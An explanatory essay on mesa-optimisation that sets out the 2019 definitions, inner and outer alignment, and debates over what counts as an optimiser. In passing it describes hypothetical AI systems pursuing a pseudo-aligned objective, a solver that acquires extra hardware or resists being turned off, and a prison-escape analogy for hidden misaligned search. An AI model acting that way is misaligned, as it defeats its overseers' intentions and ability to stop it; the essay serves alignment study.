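# Mesa-optimisation and the base-optimiser problem: do hand-written optimisation algorithms count as mesa-optimisers?

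## Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers: what the terms mean

In AI safety research, a mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that another optimiser found. The standard case is a neural network that was produced by a training algorithm and runs a search of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* because they saw two dangers in such a network. It might optimise when nobody meant it to, and it might optimise for something other than its training objective. Read literally, their definition may also cover ordinary hand-written software, such as a route planner, which few people would call a mesa-optimiser.

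### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. In a new network these numbers are random and the outputs are useless. To train the network, engineers choose a loss, which is a function that turns the network's performance on some examples into a single number, higher for worse. For a network that labels photographs, the loss is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. Gradient descent then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The algorithm shifts every parameter a small way in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next examples and does the same again:

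θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Suppose a network had only one parameter, w, and its loss were (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step moves w to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the second step moves w to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. A large modern network has billions of parameters and a much more complicated loss, but each step has the same form.

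The engineers choose the loss and the rule for making corrections. They do not choose the final values of the parameters, and they often cannot tell what computation those values add up to. The correction rule itself is usually the work of people: *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* describes networks as typically trained with *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026)

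 hand-designed algorithms, meaning gradient descent and variants of it such as Adam and Muon.

### What makes something an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of options (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimiser by this definition, with the possible parameter settings as its options and the loss as its objective. A planning algorithm is also an optimiser, since it searches possible plans for one that does well by some criterion.

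Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. The paper therefore separates what a system has been "optimised to" do, its purpose, from what it "optimises for", its goal. Every AI system has a purpose, because somebody or something adjusted it until it did a job well, but many have no goal. For example, training optimises an image classifier to have a low error rate, but the trained classifier does not generally run any optimisation when it processes a photograph.

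Other researchers define optimisation by behaviour. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained on the AI alignment podcast AXRP in 2021 that he and his co-authors defined it by a system's internals because they wanted to know how likely training is to produce an optimiser. Two networks can behave identically on every training example while one searches and the other follows a collection of rules of thumb, and they may behave very differently on new examples. Which one training produces depends partly on how simple each is internally, so the question is hard to study without describing the internals.

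### Two optimisers, two objectives

The paper's glossary defines a base optimiser as an optimiser that searches through algorithms according to some objective, called the base objective. In machine learning, the base optimiser is normally gradient descent, and each setting of the parameters is a different algorithm in the search. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, the base objective is generally the expected total reward.

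The learned algorithm is whatever algorithm the base optimiser finds. It may be a set of rules of thumb with no search in it. If it is itself an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose between its outputs is its mesa-objective. For example, a network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the plan with the most desirable result would be a mesa-optimiser. The term would refer to the whole trained network. The paper warns against picturing a small agent that has developed inside the network, which the plainer name "inner optimiser" had often led readers to do.

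Programmers write the base objective, but in the cases that worried Hubinger and colleagues, the network acquires its mesa-objective through training, which settles on some objective that produces good scores. After training, the network's output no longer depends directly on the base objective. A mesa-optimiser chooses its actions by the mesa-objective alone, so how well those actions serve the base objective depends on how closely the two objectives agree in the situations the network now meets.

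### The maze with red doors

The paper illustrates a disagreement between the two objectives with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives the agent 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The doors in the training mazes all happen to be red, so a second objective, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, gives the same scores throughout training, provided that nothing else the agent can reach is red. After training, the agent enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

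| Where the agent ends up | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| A red door, in training | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door, after training | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door, after training | 0 | 1 |

Training contains only the first of these situations. An agent that aims at doors and an agent that aims at red things earn the same rewards in it, so the rewards don't lead gradient descent to favour either. In the new mazes, the first agent goes to the blue door, and the second goes just as capably to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the first agent robustly aligned, because its objective also agrees with the base objective in new conditions, and they call the second pseudo-aligned.

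A more familiar kind of failure is that an agent might also get lost in the new mazes. On AXRP, Hubinger distinguished the two failures with a variant of the example. The training mazes are small and have a green arrow at the exit, while the later mazes are larger and have the arrow somewhere in the middle. An agent that cannot solve the larger mazes has lost its competence, whereas one that can solve them but stops at the arrow is competently pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that seeks the exit and one that seeks the arrow behave the same way in training, so Hubinger looked to the inductive biases of training, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that score equally well.

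The agent's behaviour in the two mazes does not prove that it is a mesa-optimiser. A network that had only learned to turn towards red would make the same mistake without comparing plans, and it would have no mesa-objective. The example shows how two objectives can agree in training and diverge later, but whether a given network contains a mesa-objective depends on how it works internally.

### Outer and inner alignment

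What a mesa-optimiser pursues can differ from what people want for two reasons. The base objective may not match what the designers intend, and the mesa-objective may not match the base objective. Preventing the first mismatch is called outer alignment, and preventing the second is called inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues chose these names because the inner mismatch is within the machine-learning system, while the outer one is between the system and the people outside it.

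Suppose the designers of the maze agent wanted it to leave the building, but some of the doors open into cupboards. An agent that aimed for doors would sometimes walk into cupboards because the reward was wrong, which is a failure of outer alignment. If doors were exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent searched for routes to red things, the reward would be right and inner alignment would have failed. Both failures can occur together. An agent with no mesa-objective cannot have an inner alignment problem in this strict sense, though it can still go wrong in new surroundings.

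Hubinger kept the strict sense in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). He used "objective robustness" for the broader problem of a trained system whose behaviour fits the wrong objective in new conditions, and made inner alignment the part of that problem that concerns mesa-optimisers. Both the crude red-seeking network and the searching one fail at objective robustness, but only the searching one also fails at inner alignment.

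Later usage is looser, including Hubinger's own. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he described outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalise in misaligned ways. The second description includes neither search nor a mesa-objective, so a recent report of an inner alignment failure is not by itself evidence that anyone has found a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense.

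### One level up and one level down

The prefix in "mesa-optimiser" contrasts with the one in an older term, "meta-optimisation". A meta-optimiser is a system whose task is to produce or tune an optimiser. When gradient descent trains a network, a meta-optimiser works one level above gradient descent, for instance by adjusting the step size. In mesa-optimisation, the additional optimiser is one level below gradient descent, because the network being trained is itself an optimiser.

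Learned optimisers, small networks that replace the hand-written correction rule, give a current example of the upper level. The one that *Celo2* (2026) builds on takes in a network's parameters, their gradient and a running record of earlier steps, and outputs the next correction, so it can replace Adam. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), researchers trained a learned optimiser of 37,389 parameters on the task of training four small networks, each with fewer than 10,000 parameters. They then used it to train kinds of network it had not been trained on, including language models of the BERT and GPT types. This setup has three levels: the process that trained the learned optimiser, the learned optimiser itself, and the network it trains.

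Hubinger and colleagues accept that meta-optimisation produces a learned optimiser of a kind, but not the kind they mean by "mesa-optimiser". In meta-optimisation the task itself is to optimise, whereas in mesa-optimisation the task could be anything, and the system ends up optimising because that helps with the task, as planning helps in a maze. The glossary entry leaves out this condition and defines a mesa-optimiser as "a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer".

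A system is a meta-optimiser or a mesa-optimiser only relative to another system, so one system can be both. The paper's example comes from Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services that develop further services in a long chain. A service in the middle of the chain is a meta-optimiser relative to the service it develops, and it may also be a mesa-optimiser relative to the service that developed it.

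The paper took the word "mesa" from Joe Cheal, who had proposed it as the opposite of "meta" in an article on neuro-linguistic programming, a school of coaching and therapy. Cheal wanted a Greek word for "inside" or "within". Hubinger and colleagues translate it as "below", which fits their picture of levels better than it fits the Greek meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) explains the intended sense of "mesa" as going down a level, where "meta" means going up one.

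Mesa-optimisers were earlier called "optimization daemons". The term comes from Arbital's article *Optimization daemons*, which presents humans as daemons of natural selection. The LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name dates the article to "probably" 2016. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term because it had grown out of discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations that they thought could mislead.

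### Who or what may be a base optimiser

The definition of a mesa-optimiser depends on that of a base optimiser, which is an optimiser that searches through algorithms according to an objective. This definition does not require gradient descent, a neural network or even a computer. Hubinger and colleagues say they will generally think of the base optimiser as a straightforward algorithm rather than an intelligent agent, but they add that some of their considerations also apply to an agent. They also offer evolution as a base optimiser, though they do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

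In a comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a reader proposed treating the human who designs an AI system as the base optimiser. The person who replied accepted this as a valid view, though not their own. So the 2019 definition requires that a base optimiser found the mesa-optimiser, but leaves open whether a programmer who tries out one program after another and keeps the one that works best also counts as a base optimiser.

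## The argument that every hand-written optimiser is a mesa-optimiser

If a programmer can be a base optimiser, some very ordinary software turns out to be a mesa-optimiser. Take A* (pronounced "A star"), a widely used algorithm for finding the shortest route across a map. The argument that A* is a mesa-optimiser has four premises:

1. A programmer searches through possible programs for one that serves an aim.
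2. Whatever searches through algorithms according to an objective is a base optimiser.
3. Some of the programs that programmers find in this way, such as A*, are optimisers.
4. An optimiser that a base optimiser finds is a mesa-optimiser.

Therefore A* is a mesa-optimiser.

A chess program that looks several moves ahead would serve as an example just as well as A*. The conclusion follows if each word keeps the same meaning throughout, so anyone who finds it absurd has to reject a premise or show that a word such as "search" changes meaning between premises.

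### Support for the premises in the 2019 paper

Premise 2 comes almost word for word from the glossary of Hubinger and colleagues, but it leaves out the condition that whatever searches through the algorithms must itself be an optimiser, with its objective represented inside it. Under the paper's definitions, then, the argument works only if the programmer is an optimiser in this sense, because otherwise the programmer can't be a base optimiser.

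In the paper's bottle-cap example, the cap is not an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues say the optimiser is "the human that designed the bottle cap", because the designer searched through the space of possible tools for one that would do the job. A programmer looking for a program to do a job is in much the same position. But unlike a bottle cap, a program is an algorithm, which is what a base optimiser has to search through.

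The bottle-cap example is decent evidence for premise 1, but it is only an illustration. It is meant to show that a thing can be the product of optimisation without optimising anything itself, so somebody else had to have done the optimising. The paper does not say that the designer has an explicitly represented objective, although its definition of an optimiser requires one. Nor does it call programmers base optimisers. It mostly describes them as the people who write the base objective and whose intentions that objective ought to match. Premise 1 therefore goes one step further than the paper does.

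The glossary's definitions support premise 4. A mesa-optimiser must be a learned algorithm, but the glossary defines learned algorithms as the algorithms that "a base optimizer is searching through", with no mention of training, data or parameters. A* can therefore qualify even though nobody trained it. If a programmer is a base optimiser, every program that the programmer considers is a learned algorithm, including the rejected ones, and any of them that is an optimiser is a mesa-optimiser. LessWrong's reference page *Mesa-Optimization* uses even broader wording, in which a base optimiser "creates a second optimizer", although the page first refers to a learned model.

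The body of the paper says that programmers do not specify the mesa-objective directly, a remark that the glossary entry does not include. The person who writes a route planner does specify exactly what it should minimise, so if the remark is part of the definition, premise 4 is false as it stands. If the remark only describes what happens in machine learning, it does not refute premise 4.

Premise 3 needs the least defence on the 2019 definition, since Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that planning algorithms are optimisers. Other writers have put A* in the same class. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay on whether training tends to produce networks that search, defines "search" as a process that evaluates several candidates before returning the best one, and treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. Its central examples are gradient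 descent and A*, and its central counter-example is a thermostat.

Some people want "optimiser" to mean more than this. The discussion *Two senses of "optimizer"* distinguishes search procedures in general from something closer to an agent. A contributor there proposes keeping "optimiser" for the broad sense and using "agent" for an optimiser that searches over what its own action should be. A* is an optimiser under that proposal, but it would not be if the word applied only to agents.

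### A delivery planner

Suppose a firm wants fast deliveries and asks a programmer for software to direct its vans. The programmer considers a fixed list of routes, a rule that always turns towards the customer, and an A* planner that minimises distance. The programmer tests all three on past deliveries between villages, where vans travel at the same speed on every road. A* gives the fastest deliveries, so the programmer keeps it.

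The firm then uses the planner in a town where two routes lead from the depot to a customer. One is 10 km long and takes 40 minutes because of traffic. It reaches the high street after 5 km, with 5 km left to go. The other is a ring road that is 12 km long, takes 20 minutes and has a junction 6 km from either end.

A* keeps a list of places from which it could extend a route. For each place n on the list, it adds up two numbers:

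f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the distance by road from the depot to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance that remains. This planner uses the straight-line distance to the customer as its estimate, which can never be longer than the distance by road. In this example, the straight-line distance is 9 km from the depot, 4 km from the start of the high street and 5 km from the junction. At each step, A* removes the place with the lowest f from the list and adds the places that the roads lead to from there. It stops when the place it removes is the customer's location.

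| Step | Place taken off the list | Places added, with g + h = f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot (f = 9) | High street: 5 + 4 = 9. Junction: 6 + 5 = 11 |
| 2 | High street (f = 9) | Customer: 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 3 | Customer (f = 10) | None, because the search is over |

At the third step, the junction is still on the list with an f of 11. Because the estimate is never too high, any route through the junction must be at least 11 km long. A* has already found a 10 km route, so it can stop without adding up the full length of the ring road. The calculation doesn't include travel times, so the planner sends the van down the high street, and the delivery takes 40 minutes when it could have taken 20.

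The planner fits the 2019 definition of an optimiser: its options are routes, and its objective, total distance, is written in its code. The firm wants fast deliveries, and the programmer chose between programs by how fast the trial deliveries were, so on the argument's terms speed is the base objective. Distance, which the planner uses to choose between routes, is its mesa-objective. The two objectives favoured the same routes on the village roads but different routes in town, much as reaching a door and reaching something red favoured different paths in the maze.

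In the paper's vocabulary, this is a failure of inner alignment. The programmer's criterion was what the firm wanted, so outer alignment held, but the planner's criterion was different. If the firm had asked for short routes when it meant fast ones, and the programmer had judged the programs by distance, the failure would have been one of outer alignment. The planner's criterion would have matched the programmer's, but neither would have been what the firm wanted.

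The programmer can also find the planner's objective by reading the code, and can change it without changing the search procedure. Suppose the planner counts minutes instead of kilometres. Each half of the high street route takes 20 minutes and each half of the ring road takes 10. The programmer estimates the remaining time at one minute per kilometre in a straight line, which is faster than any van can go. The high street now has an f of 20 + 4 = 24, and the junction has 10 + 5 = 15. A* therefore takes the junction first, reaches the customer by the ring road at 20 minutes, and stops, because 20 is less than 24.

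### Gradient descent as a mesa-optimiser

Gradient descent is the standard example of a base optimiser, as opposed to a mesa-optimiser, but people invented it too, so the same premises apply. Researchers looked for procedures that would train networks well, and kept the ones that did. Gradient descent is an optimiser by the 2019 definition, so it must also be a mesa-optimiser, and its base optimisers are the people who devised it. Its mesa-objective is whatever loss an engineer supplies.

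Gradient descent can, without contradiction, be a mesa-optimiser relative to its inventors and a base optimiser relative to the network it trains. Hubinger relabels it in a similar way on AXRP, where he describes mesa-optimisation as the case in which gradient descent "itself becomes a meta optimizer". Gradient descent runs exactly as before in that case, but gets the new name because the network it trains has started to optimise. In the four-premise argument, it gets a new name because of the people who invented it.

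The essay *The human's role in mesa optimization* also places people above gradient descent, treating the engineer as a third optimiser alongside gradient descent and the network. Engineers select the network's architecture, adjust the training settings and run experiments, usually to make the resulting system as capable as possible. The essay responds to the view that gradient descent is too crude to find a network that optimises. Even if that is true of gradient descent on its own, the essay argues, engineers who want capable systems will keep changing the set-up until it produces such a network. This supports the idea behind premise 1, that people who build AI systems are themselves searching.

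But the essay calls the engineer a "meta optimizer", not a base optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues exclude meta-optimisation, where the task itself is to optimise, from mesa-optimisation. Gradient descent arguably falls under that exception, since the people who devised it wanted an optimiser. The delivery planner is harder to exclude. The firm's task was to deliver parcels, and the programmer used a search because it helps with that, just as planning helps an agent in a maze. Someone could reply that finding a good route is already an optimisation task, in which case the exception would cover the planner too. The glossary omits the exception, so under its definition both gradient descent and the planner are mesa-optimisers.

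### From the programmer up to evolution

The programmer is also a product of evolution. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution, to a first approximation, as selecting organisms for their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. In their analogy, the human brains that evolution produced are mesa-optimisers. Others, such as LessWrong, call humans mesa-optimisers of natural selection without treating this as an analogy.

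Astral Codex Ten describes how this could have happened. Simple organisms had fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. More complicated animals had drives such as hunger and lust, and worked out for themselves how to satisfy them in each situation. The example given is the writer opening the fridge to eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution is responsible for the hunger, but the writer's brain came up with the plan to open the fridge.

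If that account is right, a programmer is a mesa-optimiser relative to evolution and a base optimiser relative to the delivery planner. The longest chain so far has four levels. Evolution produced people, people devised gradient descent, and gradient descent trains networks, some of which may run searches of their own. Every member of the chain except evolution is then a mesa-optimiser, provided the network is an optimiser.

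How one divides up such a chain makes little difference. Hubinger and colleagues note that, in Drexler's chain of AI services, one could treat the next-to-last service as the base optimiser of the last, or treat everything above the last service as a single base optimiser. By the same reasoning, the delivery planner is a mesa-optimiser whether its base optimiser is the programmer alone or evolution and the programmer together.

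Under this argument, almost every optimiser is a mesa-optimiser, including those that people write, those that training produces and those that evolved. An optimiser found by a program that searches for other programs also counts. A programmer who copies A* from a textbook has not searched for it, but whoever devised it presumably did. Evolution, if it is an optimiser, is not a mesa-optimiser, because no earlier search produced it. An optimiser that arose by pure chance would not be one either, for example a random string of instructions that happened to find shortest routes. Because such exceptions are rare, calling something a mesa-optimiser adds little to calling it an optimiser.

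### Which premise each reply denies

One can deny premise 1 by saying that programmers reason their way to a program instead of searching among candidates. One can deny premise 2 by requiring a base optimiser to have a definite objective and a mechanical way of applying it, and excluding human designers or evolution on that ground. One can deny premise 3 for A* by saying that an optimiser must do more than search, for example by choosing its own actions as an agent does. Someone who accepts the programmer as a base optimiser can still deny premise 4 by saying that a mesa-optimiser's search or objective must be one that nobody wrote down.

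## What counts as an optimiser

Premise 3 of the argument, that A* and similar programs are optimisers, is true under the 2019 definition. But there are several competing definitions, and they classify route planners, thermostats, trees and people differently. Some depend on how a system works inside, and others on what it does to its surroundings.

### Internal search with an explicit objective

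According to Hubinger and colleagues, an optimiser needs an internal search and an explicit objective, so a bottle cap doesn't count because it has neither. The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher.

Filan worried that someone might use a trained network without realising that it ran its own optimisation, so he wanted a definition of an optimiser that people could check against the code before running it.

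That requirement ruled out the popular idea that a system is an optimiser if nobody can usefully predict it step by step but people can predict it by assuming it nearly maximises something. Under that definition, a system would stop being an optimiser once its source code was available, because a reader could then compute every step.

Filan also rejected definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. By such a definition, a bottle cap optimises for water in the bottle, since the water would evaporate or spill without it. Filan admitted that this example isn't decisive, because the definition could exclude anything with a simpler description, such as "rigid object". His second example was his liver, which is complicated. If it stopped working, he would soon stop earning, and his bank balance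 would be much lower. It still seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

The 2019 definition avoids both cases because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, "behavioural objective", for what a system appears from the outside to be pursuing. Formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward from observed actions, would recover. Even a brick has a behavioural objective in this sense. An objective that assigns 1 to what the brick does and 0 to anything else fits its behaviour perfectly, but we learn nothing about the brick from it.

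"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser by its internal search, but the danger it describes is in how a system behaves. A footnote says the main concern is a system that optimises for something coherent and unsafe. The paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure to do this, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient. If search isn't necessary, the definition leaves out some of the systems that pose this danger.

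Filan later wrote in a review of his post that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the definition he wanted. The 2019 definition has the right form, because it refers to a system's workings, but it doesn't provide a way to recognise a search or an explicit objective among billions of parameters. A trained network, unlike the delivery planner, has no line of code that specifies its objective.

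### Solving a problem and steering the world

In the opening post of *Two senses of “optimizer”*, Joar Skalse, one of the paper's co-authors, distinguishes two meanings of the word. An optimiser in the first sense solves a computational optimisation problem, as a computer does when it runs gradient descent or a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. An optimiser in the second sense optimises its environment, as people do when their actions reliably push the world in some direction. Skalse labelled the two senses optimizer_1 and optimizer_2, but "solving" and "steering" are easier to remember.

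A system can solve an optimisation problem without steering its environment in any particular direction. A linear program solver finds the values that maximise a weighted sum within certain limits, but if someone wired its output to the controls of a simulated robot, there would be no reason to expect the robot to head anywhere in particular. Skalse's example of steering without solving is a simple "tabular" reinforcement learning agent, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and adjusts the entries as rewards come in. The agent comes to push its environment in a definite direction, yet Skalse says that it runs no optimisation algorithm internally. One could dispute this, since picking the best entry from a row of the table is a comparison of options, if a very small one.

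A reader of the post objected that a SAT solver has no quantity to maximise or minimise, because a formula is either true or false. Another reader answered that the solver tries to set as many variables as it can without a conflict. The number of variables set has a known maximum, and the solver stops when it reaches it.

Skalse drew the distinction because he thought that some arguments about AI risk move from solving to steering without justification. His main example is a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software that people intend as a mere tool. Bostrom suggests that the software, while searching for a solution, might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse accepts that a powerful tool would be very good at solving, but he sees no argument for why it would start to steer.

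Solving a problem is different from steering the physical world, even though a computer is part of that world and solving could be described as steering the computer's own memory. Skalse anticipated this objection and compared two machines. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. Only the second machine is steering the state of the computer it runs on, and it may well be the worse solver.

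One commenter argued that every solver steers, because a real SAT solver works by rearranging matter and its designers have only restricted it to rearranging a small part of the world. Others replied that any running computer changes its surroundings somehow, but that steering means systematically bringing about a particular state. The reply seems right for ordinary solvers, but the restriction can fail. Suppose a system searches for the program that will produce an answer soonest, and scores each program by its actual effect on the waiting time. The winner might be a program that gets onto the internet and obtains more hardware. If the system instead scored programs by a fixed formula for estimating speed, the extra hardware would not improve that program's score. Whether a solver steers can therefore depend on whether it scores candidates by their actual effects or by a fixed formula.

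A system that only searches for solutions can still have at least one of the problems described in the 2019 paper. As another commenter pointed out, every search has an objective, and that objective may be wrong. The delivery planner in the earlier example does only this, and it still sends the van into traffic.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) responded to the mesa-optimisation work. Commenting on Skalse's post, Demski said he thought they were pointing at the same distinction, though his own version was perhaps broader and less sharp. A selection process constructs an option, evaluates it and tries again, and only its final output matters. One of Demski's examples is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that can try many candidate solutions before settling on one. A control process has a single attempt. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which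 adjusts its fins in response to its sensors and flies only one path. Every movement matters and affects which movements are available next.

Selection and control need different measures of optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. For a selection process, one can compare the output with an option picked at random. A guided missile, which is a control process, flies only one path, so anyone measuring its optimisation has to decide which other paths it might have flown, and may also have to guess its target.

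Demski read the 2019 definition as covering selection but not control, and he thought this choice was not obviously right. On his reading, the definition excludes the bottle cap, but also plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments without any identifiable stored target. It probably excludes guided missiles too. A missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but as far as Demski knew (he wasn't sure about real ones), it works out its course by formula. It would then have no goal in the paper's sense, even though it explicitly calculates how to hit something.

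A chess program combines control and selection. It is a controller because it can't take back its moves in a game against an opponent, and it chooses each move by selection, examining many possible continuations. Demski says the best way we know of to build a powerful controller is to put search inside it. The delivery van is also a controller guided by a selection process, A*. A selection process can also contain a controller. A good search algorithm has to choose which option to examine next, and this is a control problem because the computing time used on each option can't be recovered.

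Demski tried several ways to turn the distinction into a definition and found exceptions to each:

- Selection might mean having perfect feedback about every option. But gradient descent often works from imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.
- In a control process, earlier choices might change what later choices are worth. But a gambler who keeps choosing between slot machines with fixed odds faces the same options every time, and Demski still calls this control, because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from each pull.
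- Selection might be whatever cares only about the end result. But natural selection looks more like a process in which every step counts.

He eventually suggested that the two words may mainly describe two ways of analysing a system, rather than two kinds of system, and said he was probably "still somewhat confused". His examples are more useful than any of the criteria he tried.

### Systems that return to a target

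A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on as long as nobody unscrews it, but this one would stay on against almost any opposition. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its definition of an optimizing system on that kind of robustness. Such a system tends to move towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

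Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It minimises (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.05, a first guess of 1 moves to 1.2, then to about 1.33 and then to about 1.39, on its way to 1.414. Suppose that somebody now overwrites the estimate with the number 2. The slope there is 16, so the next step moves the estimate down by 0.8 to 1.2, and the program carries on as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (The basin is smaller than Flint claims, however. A negative estimate leads to the negative root, and an estimate of exactly 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero.)

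The same definition applies to builders with a plan and a pile of materials. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. The definition also covers a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, and a ball on the side of a valley, which still rolls to the bottom after a nudge. Billiard balls don't meet it, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle of water with its cap on doesn't meet it either, because a drop that escapes doesn't return, so the system reaches its target of having all the water inside only if it starts there.

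In these examples, Flint classifies the whole system, meaning the cap, bottle and water together, or the tree with its soil and air. He thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part does the optimising. A robot moving a vase divides neatly into an optimiser and the object it acts on, but a tree doesn't. Flint compares asking whether the liver optimises the bank balance to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

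The test gives an odd result for A*. In the delivery example, after two steps the planner has recorded a 10 km route to the customer through the high street, and its list still includes the ring road junction, with an f of 11. If somebody now overwrites the 10 with 15, A* takes the junction first, finds the customer at 12 km by the ring road, and returns that as the shortest route. It never goes back to correct the error. A van that ran A* afresh at every junction would be much more robust, because after a wrong turn it would plan again from where it was, but then the optimizing system is the van, the planner and the roads together.

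Some programs find a minimum directly, without intermediate estimates that someone could disturb. To minimise (w − 3)², a program can set the slope, 2(w − 3), to zero and solve for w, which gives 3. Flint could reply that the computer still passes through a series of physical states. But whether the program qualified would then depend on how well the computer tolerates damage, which has little to do with whether the program optimises.

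A reviewer of Flint's essay complained that the definition is close to what mathematicians already call an attractor, and that it omits learning. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and that without this condition, the study of dangerous optimisation would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming. Flint does say that agents are only a subset of optimizing systems, so the complaint counts more against using the definition in AI safety than against its account of optimisation.

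### Optimisers that are easy to re-aim

Another proposal relies on description length, which is roughly how many words or lines of code it takes to specify something. On this account, a thing is an optimiser if, for each of a wide range of other functions, a short, concrete change to it would produce a system that scores unusually high on that function. The description of the change must be much shorter than a description of such a system from scratch.

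The delivery planner passes easily. A few edits would make it minimise minutes instead of kilometres, and the same search could also minimise tolls or fuel. A toaster fails because it makes toast very well but is of little help in building anything else. A rock also fails, because "this rock, except that it is great at optimising" isn't a concrete change. Flint has a similar notion, retargetability, but he treats it as a way in which optimizing systems differ. He counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, even though nobody can give it a new destination with a tiny adjustment.

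Specialised chess programs are a difficulty for the proposal. A program full of chess-specific rules of thumb, perhaps with a manual of openings, is hard to convert to draughts, backgammon or Go, yet it plainly seems to optimise. The reply was that the conversion needn't be easy. As long as the program contains a planning algorithm, one can keep that part and replace the chess knowledge, which takes a shorter description than starting from nothing. This lets the chess program count as an optimiser, but it makes the test very broad. A Python interpreter, the software that runs programs written in Python, also shortens the description of almost any high-scoring program, and nobody would call it an optimiser for that reason.

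### Do people search explicitly?

The 2019 paper gives human brains as an example of mesa-optimisers. Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), argued that people clearly fail the paper's definition, because most of the optimisation they do is implicit. In the discussion that followed, he added that a person making a decision usually considers three or four options at most, so most of the optimisation happens in whatever brought those options to mind. He saw little reason to believe that the brain scores even those few against an explicit objective.

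Barnett's other example is an agent in a maze with keys and chests. In training, heading for the nearest key is a good stand-in for the real objective. The agent's network can do this with a simple rule: if a key is in sight, move towards it, and otherwise follow the wall. The network's only comparison is at the end, when it picks the action with the highest output, though an observer might think the agent wants keys and compares plans for getting them. Like the network that had only learned to turn towards red, this agent could keep chasing keys where they are no longer useful without being a mesa-optimiser.

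Several commenters thought that Barnett had gone too far in denying that people are optimisers. One suggested that the September 11 attackers had searched through possible plans for those that served their aim. Another gave the example of a person trying to get out of debt. Barnett granted that someone who listed possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and picked the cheapest would count as an optimiser, but he had in mind more typical behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food or talking to people.

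They also disagreed about the word "explicit". A commenter suggested that the brain's objective might be encoded in the connections of one of its neural networks, and asked why that shouldn't count. Barnett called an objective explicit only if it can be extracted easily, and he predicted that extracting a coherent one from a human brain would be very difficult. This standard is stricter than anything in the 2019 definition. It would also exclude many trained networks, the kind of system the definition was meant for, because their objectives are hard to read.

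The most useful reply is a thought experiment about designing a prison for three people. Alice thinks only about escape, and eats, works and makes friends only as far as it helps her get out. Carol reads, works and socialises, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends about half an hour, scattered through the day, watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and another half-hour before bed thinking hard about how to escape.

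Bob's days look almost exactly like Carol's, but for the prison's designer he is far closer to Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five fail at once, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if the failures are independent. They won't be independent for Alice or Bob, because both will look for a situation in which all five layers fail together, though Bob will take longer to find one. The commenter concluded that the important question is whether explicit optimisation for a misaligned goal explains any non-negligible part of a system's behaviour, not whether it explains all of it.

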